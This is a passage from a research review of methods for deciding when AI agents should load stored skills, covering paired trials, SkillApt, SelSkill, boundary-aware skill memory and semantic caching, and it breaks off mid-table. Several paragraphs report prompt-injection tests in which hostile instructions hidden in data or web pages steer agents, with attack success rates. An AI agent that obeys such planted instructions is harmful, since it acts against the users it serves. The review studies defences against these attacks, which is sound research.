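Neither difference in correct answers is statistically significant. SkillApt declined to load the skill on 22 more questions than averaging all twelve outcomes did, and on 20 of these the skill would only have added cost. This favours using similarity, but the version with the first five outcomes cost even less, and Guo and colleagues conclude that their experiment can't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of using more or less evidence.

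The results for individual skills suggest why similarity made little difference. SkillApt never loaded 12 of the 20 skills and always loaded 2, so it distinguished between questions for only the other 6. The two skills it always loaded account for 9 of its 15 rescued answers. Most of the benefit came from finding out which skills were worth having, and a short paired test of each skill is enough to do that.

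This is the most direct test so far of the similarity gate's main assumption, but it is small, and SkillApt and the version that used the first five outcomes differed by only three answers. SkillApt compares only wording. A learned embedding might have done better or worse, but nobody tested one.

More complex ways of using the evidence did worse. A logistic regression trained on the pairs from all 20 skills at once reached 83.8%, because it loaded the skill on only 4 of the 18 questions that needed it. Conditions that a language model wrote from the same pairs, an idea borrowed from boundary-aware skill memory, reached 85.6%.

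### Wrong skills, other models and new skills

A library search sometimes returns the wrong skill. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of this on 199 further tasks with three runs each. The model got 81.4% right with no skill, 83.4% with the right one and 78.4% with the wrong skill that BM25, the word-matching method, ranked highest. The wrong skill corrected 6 answers that the model got wrong without a skill and spoiled 12 that it got right, a net loss that isn't statistically significant. In 169 tasks it only raised the cost. The right skill helped less clearly than one might expect, correcting 13 answers and spoiling 9.

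Some of these changes were due to chance. When Guo and colleagues ran the 12 spoiled tasks again, twice with the wrong skill and twice with no skill, the harm persisted in only 6. SkillApt is vulnerable to such noise because it stores one pair per question, and a single false rescue can be enough to make it load a skill.

The gain was also smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With new evidence collected from that model, SkillApt raised Claude's success on 80 questions from 65.0% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 82.5% to 91.3% on the same questions. The confidence interval for Claude runs from a loss of 3.75 points to a gain of 13.75. SkillApt also loaded the skill on all five questions that Claude answered correctly without it and incorrectly with it.

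A second test used 12 new skills and 240 questions:

| Policy | Logic, of 160 | Medical calculations, of 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never load | 124 | 73 | 197 |
| Always load | 140 | 63 | 203 |
| Language model judges from the text | 138 | 64 | 202 |
| SkillApt | 136 | 73 | 209 |

SkillApt had the highest total, but its lead of 2.9 points over the judging model isn't statistically significant. It had most of its evidence for the logic questions, but did slightly worse on them than always loading. It had at most four past pairs for each medical skill and never loaded those skills. Loading them would have lowered the score from 73 to 63. SkillApt's whole advantage came from its rule of not loading a skill until some evidence favours it.

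Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, examined how much such results depend on the agent. They ran 87 tasks with and without the supplied skills, using nine combinations of three models and three harnesses (the programs that manage a model's tools and context). On 32 of the tasks (36.8%), the same skills raised the pass rate in some combinations and lowered it in others. Some of these mixed results will be due to chance, but the records also include cases where a recommended procedure hindered an agent that struggled to carry it out.

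Cheng and colleagues also found relevance to be an unreliable guide. For 23 tasks, they retrieved the five most relevant skills from a collection of 37,596 public ones. In 23.2% of the comparisons, a lower-ranked skill did better than the top-ranked one. They then ranked the same candidates by how well each supported the basic operations the task requires. This ranking, which resembles Smyth and Keane's adaptation-guided retrieval, raised the pass rate of the top-ranked skill by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points, a modest gain of little more than one task in 23.

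### Training the agent to skip

SkillApt leaves the agent alone and puts a gate in front of it. *Skill or Skip?* instead trains the agent itself, with a method called SelSkill, which collects its training data as follows:

1. The agent works through a task while a program records how uncertain it is about each next token.
2. The program goes back to the most uncertain points and starts new runs there with the same history. The agent has to invoke the skill in some of these runs and skip it in others.
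3. A run that completes the task beats one that doesn't. If both complete it, the shorter run wins. If both fail, the program discards the pair.
4. Training makes the agent's next three turns in the winning run more probable, relative to those in the losing run.

The third step deals with cases like the tomato. Both runs succeed, but the one without the heating skill is shorter, so the agent learns to skip the skill. SelSkill also trains on pairs of complete runs, one successful and one failed, because using only forked pairs or only complete runs gave worse results.

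The main tests used ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, and BFCL, which tests whether an agent can call software functions correctly over several turns:

| Agent | ALFWorld success | Skill calls per task | BFCL success | Skill calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 78.9% | – | 14.1% | – |
| Skills, before SelSkill training | 75.8% | 2.55 | 18.5% | 0.73 |
| Skills, after SelSkill training | 86.7% | 0.44 | 24.2% | 1.01 |

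In ALFWorld, giving the agent skills made it slightly worse until it learned to call them much less often. In BFCL, the trained agent called them more often. The share of calls that ran without an error rose from 70.9% to 100% in ALFWorld and from 44.0% to 73.5% in BFCL.

The agent without skills didn't receive the extra training, though, so some of the improvement may come from general practice at the tasks. In BFCL, success on tasks where the agent called no skill rose from 22.8% to 32.4%. The agent may have become better at the tasks, at choosing which ones to attempt without a skill, or both. The ALFWorld test also seems small. Every success rate reported for it is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests 128 test episodes, so the gain of 10.9 points would be 14 episodes.

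Two simpler remedies were less effective than SelSkill training. Instructing the agent to avoid unnecessary skill calls lowered its ALFWorld success rate to 71.9%. A separate gate, trained on the same kind of invoke-or-skip outcomes but kept outside the agent, reached 79.7%, compared with 82.8% after the first round of SelSkill training. That is a difference of four episodes out of 128.

Some of the learned restraint carried over to new skills. After training only on BFCL, the agent answered factual questions with the option of looking things up in Wikipedia. It cut its lookups from 78% to 57% of questions about well-known subjects, but only from 94% to 87% of questions about obscure ones. Accuracy rose by about two points in both groups. A gate based on marginal utility should cut more lookups for well-known subjects, because the model is more likely to know the answer already, in which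 case looking it up adds little.

### Helpful and harmful calls look alike

*Skill or Skip?* also reports 513 pairs of runs in which the agent had access to skills in only one run of each pair. Access improved the outcome in 13.5% of pairs, worsened it in 8.4% and made no clear difference in the rest. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between the task's instructions and the description of each skill the agent called. The average similarity was 0.721 where access helped, 0.719 where it hurt and 0.703 where it made no clear difference.

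No threshold could separate averages as close as 0.721 and 0.719. This fits the near-zero correlation between similarity and usefulness that Yang and colleagues found for memories. Embeddings can still help reject skills from an unrelated field, but every skill in this comparison had already looked relevant enough for the agent to call it.

One reason is that these scores compare texts that don't change while the agent works. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. It called the right skill before it had picked up the lamp, nothing happened, and it repeated the call until it ran out of steps. Picking up the lamp would not have changed the similarity between the task and the skill's description. To distinguish between the moments before and after the agent picks up the lamp, a gate has to compare the current state, including what the agent is holding.

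The usefulness of skills depended on the model, as it did with Yang and colleagues' memories. On the same 124 BFCL tasks, access to skills helped Qwen3-14B in 21 cases and hurt it in 6, whereas it helped Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 5 and hurt it in 16.

### When relevance is guaranteed

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public software engineering skills on tasks that were almost certain to be relevant to them. For each skill, a language model read the skill's text and wrote ten tasks that would exercise it in a real code repository. A separate prompt was used to turn the requirements into automatic checks. The agent attempted every task with and without the skill, in four combinations of model and harness, which produced 3,920 pairs of runs.

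The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. In 69.2% of pairs, the two results were identical, and in about half of these the agent had failed some checks, so there was room to improve. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and the other 92 had no detectable effect.

Some of the six exceptions may be due to chance. Han and colleagues tested for significance at the 5% level, which can flag about five of 98 skills even when none has any effect. The best case does look real. A skill for handling configuration files raised the share of checks passed from 59.6% to 77.3%, with a gain in all four combinations. It led the agent to use the expected software library, which half of the runs without the skill never added. But a model had written those tasks from the skill's text, so the gain might be smaller in a project that doesn't need that library.

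The most harmful skill lowered the share by 17.0 points. Harmful skills tended to contain concrete templates, which the agent followed even when the task gave different instructions, such as where to put its files. A gate that measures relevance would let such a skill through, because the skill is about the right subject.

Han and colleagues also found that 40 of the 98 skills changed from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, between two harnesses running the same model. They conclude that a skill's value depends on the configuration. That may be true, but these 40 changes are weak evidence for it. If a skill has no effect, its measured effect is equally likely to be positive or negative, so about half of such skills would change sign by chance.

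Other tests have found much larger benefits. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, in which skills chosen by experts for 87 particular tasks raised the average score by 16.6 points, although scores fell on 13 tasks. A skill chosen for a specific task differs from a public skill on the right topic, and an agent in use normally has to choose skills itself.

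Dong and colleagues designed SkillBuffBench to measure how much agents lose when they have to select skills themselves. The agents attempt each task without skills, with a skill selected by a person, and with a whole library to choose from. If $P_0$, $P_S$ and $P_A$ are the average scores in these conditions, then $P_S - P_0$ is the gain from a well-chosen skill and $P_S - P_A$ is the loss from automatic selection. With invented scores of 50%, 70% and 60%, a well-chosen skill adds 20 points and automatic selection loses 10 of them. The benchmark also records which skills the agent loaded, so researchers can tell whether the agent never found the right skill or found it and gained nothing.

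Dong and colleagues have so far published the design but no results. The benchmark contains only four tasks, in materials science and biology, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about other kinds of work.

### The price of running everything twice

These experiments require many runs. SkillBuffBench plans three repeats of each of its four tasks under every combination of 11 models, 4 harnesses, 3 skill conditions and 2 memory settings, which comes to 3,168 runs. Han and colleagues needed 7,840. For SelSkill on ALFWorld, collecting the runs for training took 11.7 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, while the training itself took 2.7 hours.

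Whether SkillApt saves tokens overall depends on how many answers the agent gives. The 240 evidence pairs took about 2,673 tokens each, or roughly 640,000 in total. SkillApt then saves about 635 tokens per answer compared with always loading the skill, so it recovers the setup tokens after around 1,000 answers, or 50 for each skill. With six pairs per skill instead of twelve, setup would have taken half as many tokens and SkillApt would have scored nearly as well (90.6%), but it would have loaded skills more often.

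Detecting small effects takes far more pairs. In the 513 runs from *Skill or Skip?*, skills had a net benefit of 5.1 points. With that mix of gains and losses, it takes about 340 pairs for the net benefit to reach twice its standard error, the usual minimum for calling an effect real. SkillApt has 12 pairs per skill, and SWE-Skills-Bench has 10 in each configuration. Samples this small can reveal a very large benefit or harm, but not an ordinary effect. A gate that has to distinguish between states needs enough pairs for every kind of state. The pairs also have to be rerun when the model changes, because a new model may no longer need the skill or may use it differently.

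All of these experiments require returning to the same starting point. Han and colleagues begin both runs from copies of the same software container, and Dong and colleagues reset a sealed test environment before each run. Outside a laboratory, restoring the starting point is often impossible. Guo and colleagues planned to replay 96 past situations from a real software project but gave up before running any, partly because nobody had saved the exact state of the project before each session.

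Restoring a saved copy can't undo some actions. If the expense assistant submits a claim and the company pays it, the second run starts with the claim already paid. A test copy of the payment system solves this only if it reacts as the real one would, and a customer who receives an email can't be copied. *Skill or Skip?* acknowledges that its benchmarks don't fully represent settings where the agent's actions have irreversible effects outside the system.

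An alternative to pairing is to toss a coin in each state, use the skill or the fallback accordingly, and compare the average results. Each state then needs only one run, and nothing has to be undone. At the success rates in SkillApt's evidence, this would take about 30% more runs than pairing, spread over 2.6 times as many states, to estimate a skill's average benefit equally precisely. Because the agent tries only one option in each state, we can't tell what the other would have done there, so a gate like SkillApt, which looks up individual rescues and harms, would need a different formula. A coin toss is also no safer than a paired trial where a single failure of the skill could do serious damage, because the agent would still run the skill in half of the states.

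## Agent logs and written conditions of use

Deployed agents can seldom run paired trials, but they keep logs and build their skill libraries from them. Guanzhi Wang and colleagues' *Voyager* (2023) describes an early and influential example, an agent of the same name that plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 writes a program for a task, the game runs it, and GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, Voyager stores the program in its library with an embedding of a short description. For each later task, Voyager retrieves the five programs whose descriptions are most similar to the new plan and situation, and puts them in the prompt.

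Voyager tests a program once, before adding it to the library, and later retrieves programs by similarity. Suppose a program for smelting iron passed its test while the agent was carrying coal. Voyager will probably retrieve that program for a later task that needs iron, whether or not the agent has coal. GPT-4 is given the agent's inventory and may detect that coal is missing, but Voyager has no separate step that checks whether the program's conditions hold.

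### What went wrong in logged runs

*Voyager*'s design raises the question of how often agents use stored skills badly. *Demystifying Agent Skills* studied this in 8,135 trial records from tasks such as debugging and running services on a command line. The researchers stored the same successful and failed runs in two forms. Workflow memory is a cleaned-up record of what the agent did. A skill is a short file distilled from that record, with steps to follow, errors to avoid and a final check. In a third condition, the agent got no stored experience.

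Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 240 sampled runs and described what had decided each one. A model then merged the 238 usable descriptions into twelve modes. A person confirmed that the descriptions fitted the runs, and independently put 95.8% of them in the same mode as the model had. Finally, a model assigned a mode to each run in 528 matched sets of three, one run per condition on the same task. Three of the twelve modes are kinds of success, which the first row combines:

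| What decided the run | No stored experience | Workflow memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 59.1% | 55.7% | 61.7% |
| Agent checked its work without running it | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Wrong algorithm | 8.3% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Wrong output format | 7.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Broken set-up | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Background service failed | 2.7% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Corrupted commands or code | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
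| Out of time | 1.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Skill guidance misapplied or ignored | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Limit of ability or safety | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Skills nearly eliminated set-up failures. Agents with workflow memory ran out of time more than twice as often as agents with skills, which the paper attributes to the failed attempts and long explorations that a raw record preserves. Agents with skills scored 6.1 percentage points higher than agents with workflow memory (confidence interval 0.8 to 11.4). They scored only 2.8 points higher than agents with no stored experience (−2.3 to 7.9), so the skills may not have helped overall.

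Misapplied or ignored guidance accounts for about a quarter of the failures with a skill. The paper counts use in the wrong context, mechanical use and superficial use as one mode, so their separate shares are unknown. These problems need different remedies. A gate could stop the agent from using a skill in the wrong context, but it can't help when the agent has the right skill and ignores it.

The instructions for writing these skills called for a section on when to use the skill and another on its preconditions. Agents still misapplied or ignored guidance in 10% of runs.

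*Demystifying Agent Skills* also tested how well agents pick a skill from a library. An embedding model ranked the right skill first in 88.3% of tasks when the library held 5 skills, and in 76.9% when it held 100. Similarity among the skills lowered accuracy more than library size did. In a library of 100, the embedding model was right 84.1% of the time if the other skills were random, but only 53.4% of the time if they resembled the right one.

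When agents worked on the tasks with the whole library available, the average share of right skills among those they opened fell from 29.6% with 5 skills to 3.3% with 100. Task success hardly changed (36.4% and 39.3%). The fall in the share probably reflects how many skills the agents opened more than bad choices. With 100 skills, one of the two agents had a share of 0.7% but still opened the right skill in about two thirds of its runs, so it must usually have opened nearly all of them. The logs don't record which ones it followed.

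### Reading causes from a log

The differences in success between the three conditions come from a controlled experiment, so they are evidence about the effect of each form of stored experience. The explanations of individual failures are weaker evidence. The judging model was given each run's outcome and condition, along with only the first 4,000 and last 8,000 characters of the transcript. It also labelled 10.4% of the runs without stored experience as successes guided by a skill. Either those labels are wrong or some benchmark tasks came with their own skills.

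Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, tested how reliable such explanations are. DRIVE is a web agent that learns from its failures and classifies each one as bad reasoning or trouble operating the page. Two people labelled 81 failed runs and settled their disagreements by discussion. A language model's labels matched theirs in 69.1% of cases, while always answering "reasoning" would have matched theirs in 58.0%.

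Many of the model's errors involved one problem leading to another. If a pop-up blocks a button and the agent then makes a series of implausible clicks, most of the log consists of bad decisions, although the pop-up caused them. A person reading the log can also mistakenly blame the decisions instead of the pop-up. To find out whether the pop-up mattered, someone would have to remove it and run the task again.

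Wrong labels can lead to worse skills. On 150 tasks, the agent succeeded 54.0% of the time with skills built from the human labels, 49.3% with skills built from the model's labels and 46.0% with no skills from failures. Deliberately reversing the model's labels lowered success to 44.7%, only two tasks fewer than with no skills from failures. The agent seems to have been tested on the same tasks that supplied the failures, so the differences might be smaller on new tasks.

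### Storing the conditions with the skill

If agents misuse skills because they overlook the conditions, one remedy is to store those conditions in a form that software can retrieve and check. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, propose *boundary-aware skill memory* (BASM), which gives each skill seven slots. Here they are with invented entries for the expense assistant:

| Slot | Entry for the expense skill |
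|---|---|
| Goal | Submit a claim for one receipt |
| Procedure | Open the form, copy the total, pick a category, submit |
| Tools | Receipt reader, expense form |
| Applicability conditions | The receipt is in the home currency and nobody has claimed it yet |
| Risk cues | "CHF" or "USD" on the receipt, a foreign address, alcohol on a lunch bill |
| Avoidance rules | Never copy a foreign total into the home-currency field |
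| Recovery notes | If the form rejects the total, read the receipt again before resubmitting |

The first three slots make up an ordinary skill. The applicability conditions describe when it is safe to start, and the risk cues are signs that a situation only looks suitable. An avoidance rule forbids a particular action, so it still applies after the skill has started. Recovery notes cover a single step that has gone wrong, so the agent doesn't have to abandon the whole procedure.

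A language model fills in each skill's slots from logged runs. It takes the goal, procedure and tools from a success, and the risk cues, avoidance rules and recovery notes from a related failure, if there is one. A program then rejects any skill with no risk cues or no avoidance rules, so when there is no related failure, the model presumably has to generate these without an example of what went wrong.

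BASM still finds skills mainly by similarity. It ranks them by a weighted sum of cosine similarity, overlap in tools and overlap between the current step and the skill's text. The prompt always includes each retrieved skill's procedure, but includes its last four slots only if they overlap enough with the current state. This saves space but risks leaving out a condition when the agent needs it. The train ticket marked "Basel–Bern, 42.00" shares no words with a rule about foreign currency, so the prompt might leave the rule out.

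A checker then examines the action $a$ that the agent proposes in state $x$:

$$G(x,a) = \prod_{s} \mathbf{1}\bigl[a \text{ breaks no avoidance rule of } s \text{ and } x \text{ meets the conditions of } s\bigr]$$

The product covers every retrieved skill $s$ whose tools or goal match the action. Each factor is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, so a single violation makes $G$ zero and the checker blocks or revises the action. Simple text and format checks run first, and a language model decides the ambiguous cases.

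As written, the formula is too strict for a library with overlapping skills. Suppose the assistant also has a skill for foreign receipts that uses the same form. On a Swiss hotel bill, the home-currency skill's condition fails, so $G$ is zero and the checker stops the assistant from using the form, even though the other skill fits. To avoid this, the checker would need information about which skill the assistant is following.

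### What the BASM experiments found

Lin and colleagues first tested how stored successes affect a model's choice when the retrieved skill looks right but calls for the wrong tool. They measured the *wrong-tool margin*, the model's internal score for the most tempting wrong tool minus its score for the best acceptable choice. A positive margin means the model prefers the wrong tool.

| What the prompt contained | Wrong-tool margin |
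|---|---|
| No skills | 7.31 |
| Two skills, procedures only | 10.71 |
| The same, plus irrelevant text of BASM's length | 6.60 |
| The same, plus extra procedural text of BASM's length | 5.14 |
| Two BASM skills | 2.26 |

Retrieving plain skills made the model more inclined to choose the wrong tool, which Lin and colleagues call the "Skill Imitation Trap". Voyager's method of storing successes and ranking them by similarity could lead an agent into this trap. BASM reduced the margin in favour of the wrong tool by 8.45 compared with plain skills. But extra procedural text of the same length reduced it by 5.57, so the content of the conditions explains only about a third of the improvement. The margin stayed positive, so the model still leaned towards the wrong tool.

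To check that the model was using the conditions, Lin and colleagues blocked its attention to that part of the prompt as it chose. The margin rose by 3.45 on a model with 8 billion parameters, while blocking other text of the same length had no such effect. On a model with 14 billion parameters, the margin rose by only 0.27. They suggest that larger models spread the information over more internal routes, but the conditions may simply have less effect on those models' choices.

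The results on whole tasks are more encouraging. AppWorld has an agent complete tasks in simulated everyday apps, and the test used 168 of them:

| Model | No memory | Procedures only | Procedures and applicability conditions | BASM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 46.4% | 53.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 66.1% | 60.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 54.8% |

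The paper's headline gain of up to 23.8 points is BASM's improvement over using no memory. Compared with plain skills, BASM gained about 10 points on the two middle models and 2 to 3 points on the others (3 points is five tasks). On BFCL, the function-calling test, it beat plain skills by about 5 points on the two smaller models and by less than half a point on the larger ones.

Applicability conditions alone came closest in this test to a simple written gate, and they weren't reliable. On AppWorld, they helped one model, hurt another and made no difference to the other two. Much of BASM's benefit on AppWorld may come from recovering after errors. With Qwen3-8B, BASM's prompts without its repair step achieved 29.2%, slightly below the score with no memory, and the repair step alone achieved 25.6%. The two together achieved 36.3%.

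When Lin and colleagues compared BASM task by task with skills padded to the same length, the two won about equally often on BFCL, and BASM was slightly ahead on AppWorld. So the full gain in benchmark scores can't count as evidence for written conditions, because some of it may come from giving the model more text about the task.

The case for warnings is stronger when someone is trying to mislead the agent. AgentDojo tests agents with malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. On this test, plain skills raised the share of successful attacks on Qwen3-8B from 8.0% to 10.0%, and adding applicability conditions raised it to 10.5%, while full BASM reduced it to 5.9%. A hidden instruction can be written to appear to satisfy a condition for using a skill, but a rule against a specific action is harder to get around.

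### Conditions on the page

BASM's conditions are mostly prose, while some of DRIVE's can be checked mechanically. Each DRIVE skill has a descriptor that specifies the web pages where it applies (for example, by a pattern in the address) and the kind of task it is for. The agent first discards every skill that doesn't match the current page, then ranks the rest by how well they fit the task. It uses at most one skill for reasoning and one for operating the page. If no skill fits, it uses ordinary clicks and typing.

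Filtering skills by page before ranking them by similarity is a sensible way to decide which ones the agent may use. A skill for filling in an address form isn't ranked while the agent is looking at search results, so it can't be chosen for its similarity. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real kinds of website, DRIVE succeeded in 52.8% of tasks, compared with 45.5% for the best agent without stored skills. But Liu and colleagues didn't test DRIVE without the page filter, so the gain could come from the skills themselves. DRIVE also needed 23% more model calls per task on the shopping site.

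### Guards against known risks

Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLHARNESS*, add conditions for safety. Their agent operates a computer through its screen, and each of its high-level skills stores three kinds of experience:

- success patterns, which pair an action with a visible sign that it is done
- lessons from failures
- risk guards, which come from observed violations of a safety policy

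A guard might require the agent to check that the user has consented before it submits their data. If the planning model judges that a guard isn't satisfied, it discards the stored action and plans the next step from scratch.

In one comparison, 1 of SkillHarness's 46 learned skills broke a safety policy, against 17 of 39 and 12 of 16 for two earlier methods. The advertised 57.1% reduction is the difference in percentage points between the average rate for those two methods and SkillHarness's 2.2%. A second test hid hostile instructions in web pages. Removing the success patterns, lessons and guards raised the share of successful attacks from 1.2% to 10.8% and lowered task success from 79.8% to 76.2%. The figures are consistent with 84 attempts, in which case successful attacks would have risen from one to nine.

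Removing the stored low-level actions changed neither number, so in that test what the agent had learned about when and how to act mattered more than having stored clicks to replay.

### Progress on the task

A page filter can't detect whether the agent still needs a skill. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent booking a trip. A skill for looking up a passport number is redundant once the agent has saved the number, though the page may look the same before and after. A skill for finding the cheapest fare fits a page of flight offers, but it can conflict with an earlier decision that the ticket must be refundable.

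The JitSkill system selects skills again as the task unfolds and keeps a record of progress. Part of the record is text that lists facts, completed steps and failed attempts. The rest is a neural network's numerical summary of the history. Both the component that chooses skills and the agent that carries them out receive the record.

A preliminary test on AppWorld shows why the record might be needed, since an agent can choose a sensible skill at every step and still lose track of what it was doing. When the system chose skills once, from the task's description, a suitable skill was among the top three at 11.5% of later decision points. Choosing again from the current context raised this to 38.5%, but task completion improved only on the two easier levels, by 2.9 and 5.6 points, and fell by 2.1 points on the hardest.

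Adding the whole history to the search lowered the result slightly, from 38.5% to 34.6%, while a short structured record reduced both repeated exploration and conflicts with earlier decisions. All three percentages are multiples of 1/26, so the test may have covered as few as 26 decision points, and the drop may reflect only one of them. The evidence for the full system is better, since its success rate on SkillsBench was 20.6% higher in relative terms than the strongest competitor's.

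### Tightening a condition after a failure

Conditions are rarely right the first time. The condition "the task is to examine something under a lamp" would have allowed every call the household agent made too early to its lamp skill. After the failure, a designer or a model could tighten the condition to "the agent is holding the lamp".

It is easy to tighten a condition too far, because one failure fits many explanations. The log can be used to compare candidates. In the expense example, a successful claim takes 1 minute, a failed one 21 and the fallback 5. Blocking a failure therefore saves 16 minutes and blocking a success wastes 4. Suppose the log contains 60 successes and 3 failures, all on foreign receipts:

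| Candidate condition | Failures blocked | Successes blocked | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hotel bills | 3 | 12 | 48 − 48 = 0 |
| No foreign currency code on the receipt | 2 | 1 | 32 − 4 = 28 |

The first candidate blocks every failure but saves no time. The second misses one failure but is clearly better. With only three failures in the log, either result could be luck. New receipts would give a fairer test.

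Whoever rewrites the condition also has to know which runs failed. *Demystifying Agent Skills* compared skills written with and without this information. When three of the five source runs had succeeded and two had failed, the agent Codex solved 78.1% of a set of terminal tasks using skills written with the outcomes visible, and 58.7% using skills written without them. When all five runs had succeeded, the two versions did about equally well. A second agent showed a similar gap even with five successes, which is hard to attribute to the outcome labels.

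Automatic refinement tends to correct conditions of use that are too loose but miss those that are too strict, because only the loose ones produce failures in the log. DRIVE repairs a skill for operating pages if the agent invokes it and nothing useful happens, for instance because a button has moved. It doesn't count a failure when a descriptor wrongly keeps the skill from being retrieved. Learned initiation sets have the same pessimistic bias. To find out that a skill's written conditions are too narrow, the agent would have to try the skill occasionally outside them, where a mistake would do little harm.

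SkillHarness adds lessons and guards to existing skills whenever a run provides new evidence. Switching off these updates lowered success from 79.8% to 77.4% and the share of successful attacks from 1.2% to zero. Each change amounts to only one or two tasks, so the test doesn't establish whether the updates help.

### Written conditions compared with similarity

The main advantage of a written condition is that people can read it. When the Zurich office opens and the expense form starts converting currencies, an employee can delete the condition "home currency only". Nobody can make the same correction by looking at a similarity score of 0.97. A written condition can also name a single decisive detail, such as the wine on a lunch bill, that barely affects an embedding.

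How well written conditions work still depends on the model that reads them. Chen and colleagues gave SkillHarness's learned skills to five models. Attacks succeeded at most 3.6% of the time against four of them, but 31.8% of the time against MAI-UI-8B, a small model. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher rate to that model's limited ability to follow instructions. A similarity gate outside the agent doesn't depend on this ability, and neither does a mechanical check like DRIVE's page filter.

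Written conditions can also fail to reach the agent. SkillHarness shows its planner at most three lessons and three risks per skill, so the planner may not see a fourth lesson or risk. A model that summarizes a long run can leave out an important detail, and this omission, like other stored mistakes, then affects every later use. In Guo and colleagues' paired trials, conditions that a model wrote from the evidence did worse than SkillApt's similarity-weighted outcomes, although better-written conditions might narrow the gap.

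The most serious limit of written conditions is that someone must think of them, or a failure must reveal the need for them, before they can be written. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of attack can get past guards learned from old ones. Suppose the expense assistant receives its first credit note, which shows money a hotel owes the company. The note is in the home currency, nobody has claimed it and it contains no alcohol, so it meets every condition in the BASM table. A similarity gate might refuse it because the assistant has never seen anything like it.

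Using both gates would catch more bad cases but also produce more false refusals. If each gate independently refuses 5% of familiar receipts by mistake, the two together refuse 9.75%. With the times and the 10% share of unfamiliar receipts from the worked example, the extra refusals add about 0.13 minutes per claim. The second gate is worth adding only if it catches at least another 16% of the unfamiliar receipts.

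## Reusing stored answers, plans and past runs

A *semantic cache* stores a language model's answers and reuses them for similar requests. Most versions have no written conditions and no success predictor, so a similarity score alone decides whether to reuse an answer. When a request arrives, the cache does the following:

1. It computes an embedding of the request.
2. It finds the nearest stored request.
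3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it returns the stored answer. This is called a hit.
4. Otherwise it calls the model and stores the new request with its answer.

The stored answer serves as the skill, and calling the model is the fallback. A false refusal wastes one model call, while a false acceptance gives the user a wrong answer, usually with no sign of the error.

Suppose an employee asks the expense assistant, "What was the franc's exchange rate on 3 May?", and a colleague asks the same about 4 May. The requests differ by one character, so most embeddings will give them almost the same vector, but the second employee needs a different rate.

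### One threshold for every request

Early systems chose their similarity threshold by trial and error. *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) tried values from 0.6 to 0.9 and settled on 0.8, where up to 68.8% of requests were hits and over 97% of those hits were correct. *MeanCache* (2024) found that 0.78 worked best with one small embedding model, but about one match in seven was wrong at that threshold. *InstCache* (2024) ran GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, on English requests from a large collection of real chat logs. GPTCache reported hits on 22.00% of requests at a threshold of 0.9 and 17.68% at 0.95. *InstCache* then used a language model to compare the matched requests and concluded that a hit didn't reliably mean they were equivalent.

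A threshold chosen for one embedding model also can't be reused with another, because some models place all their embeddings close together. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) used a cosine threshold of 0.55 with one model. Under a second model, even random pairs of queries had an average similarity of 0.69 to 0.76, so the same threshold would have made nearly every query a hit. The right threshold depends on the data too: *KGCache* (2026), which reuses retrieved facts instead of answers, needed 0.95 for one set of questions and 0.90 for another.

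The main problem is that correct and incorrect reuse overlap in similarity, so tuning the threshold for each model and data set cannot fully separate them. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, replayed five streams of requests through several caches. In a stream of web searches, "best workout plan for weight loss" could safely reuse the answer to "best workout routine to lose weight", and the two queries had a similarity of 0.890. Yet with a threshold of 0.99 on the same stream, over 0.5% of all queries got a wrong answer in at least one run. Since only 8.6% of queries were hits, that is more than one hit in 17. Any threshold low enough to allow the workout answer would also allow those errors.

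### A separate rule for each stored answer

*Verified Semantic Prompt Caching*, by Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, calls existing semantic caches too unreliable for production. It supports this with a remark from an unnamed researcher at a car-sharing company, which is thin evidence, especially since the paper presents a rival system, vCache (2025). vCache lets the user set an error budget $\delta$, such as 1% of requests, and learns a separate rule for each stored answer.

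The rule starts from a curve for the chance that the stored answer is correct for a new request with similarity $s$:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(s-\theta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the similarity at which the chance is one half, and $\gamma$ is the steepness of the curve. An answer about one day's exchange rate should end up with a $\theta$ close to 1, because even tiny differences in the request matter, while an answer about how to reset a password can have a much lower $\theta$.

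vCache learns the curve from the requests it sends to the model. Each time, it compares the new answer with the stored one and records whether they agree. It then makes a pessimistic estimate $r$ of the chance that the stored answer is wrong, which allows for how few comparisons it has, and reuses the answer with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\delta}{r}\right).$$

With $\delta$ at 1% and $r$ at 4%, vCache reuses the answer a quarter of the time and calls the model otherwise. The overall risk for that request is at most 0.25 × 4%, or 1%. If $r$ is 1% or less, vCache always reuses the answer.

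This keeps the chance of a wrong answer to each request at or below $\delta$ if the true relationship follows a curve of this shape and requests are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. An answer is wrong here if the comparison between answers counts it as wrong.

Cui and colleagues tested vCache against Surplus, a cache of their own. At a budget of 1%, the two caches had these hit rates:

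| Stream | vCache | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
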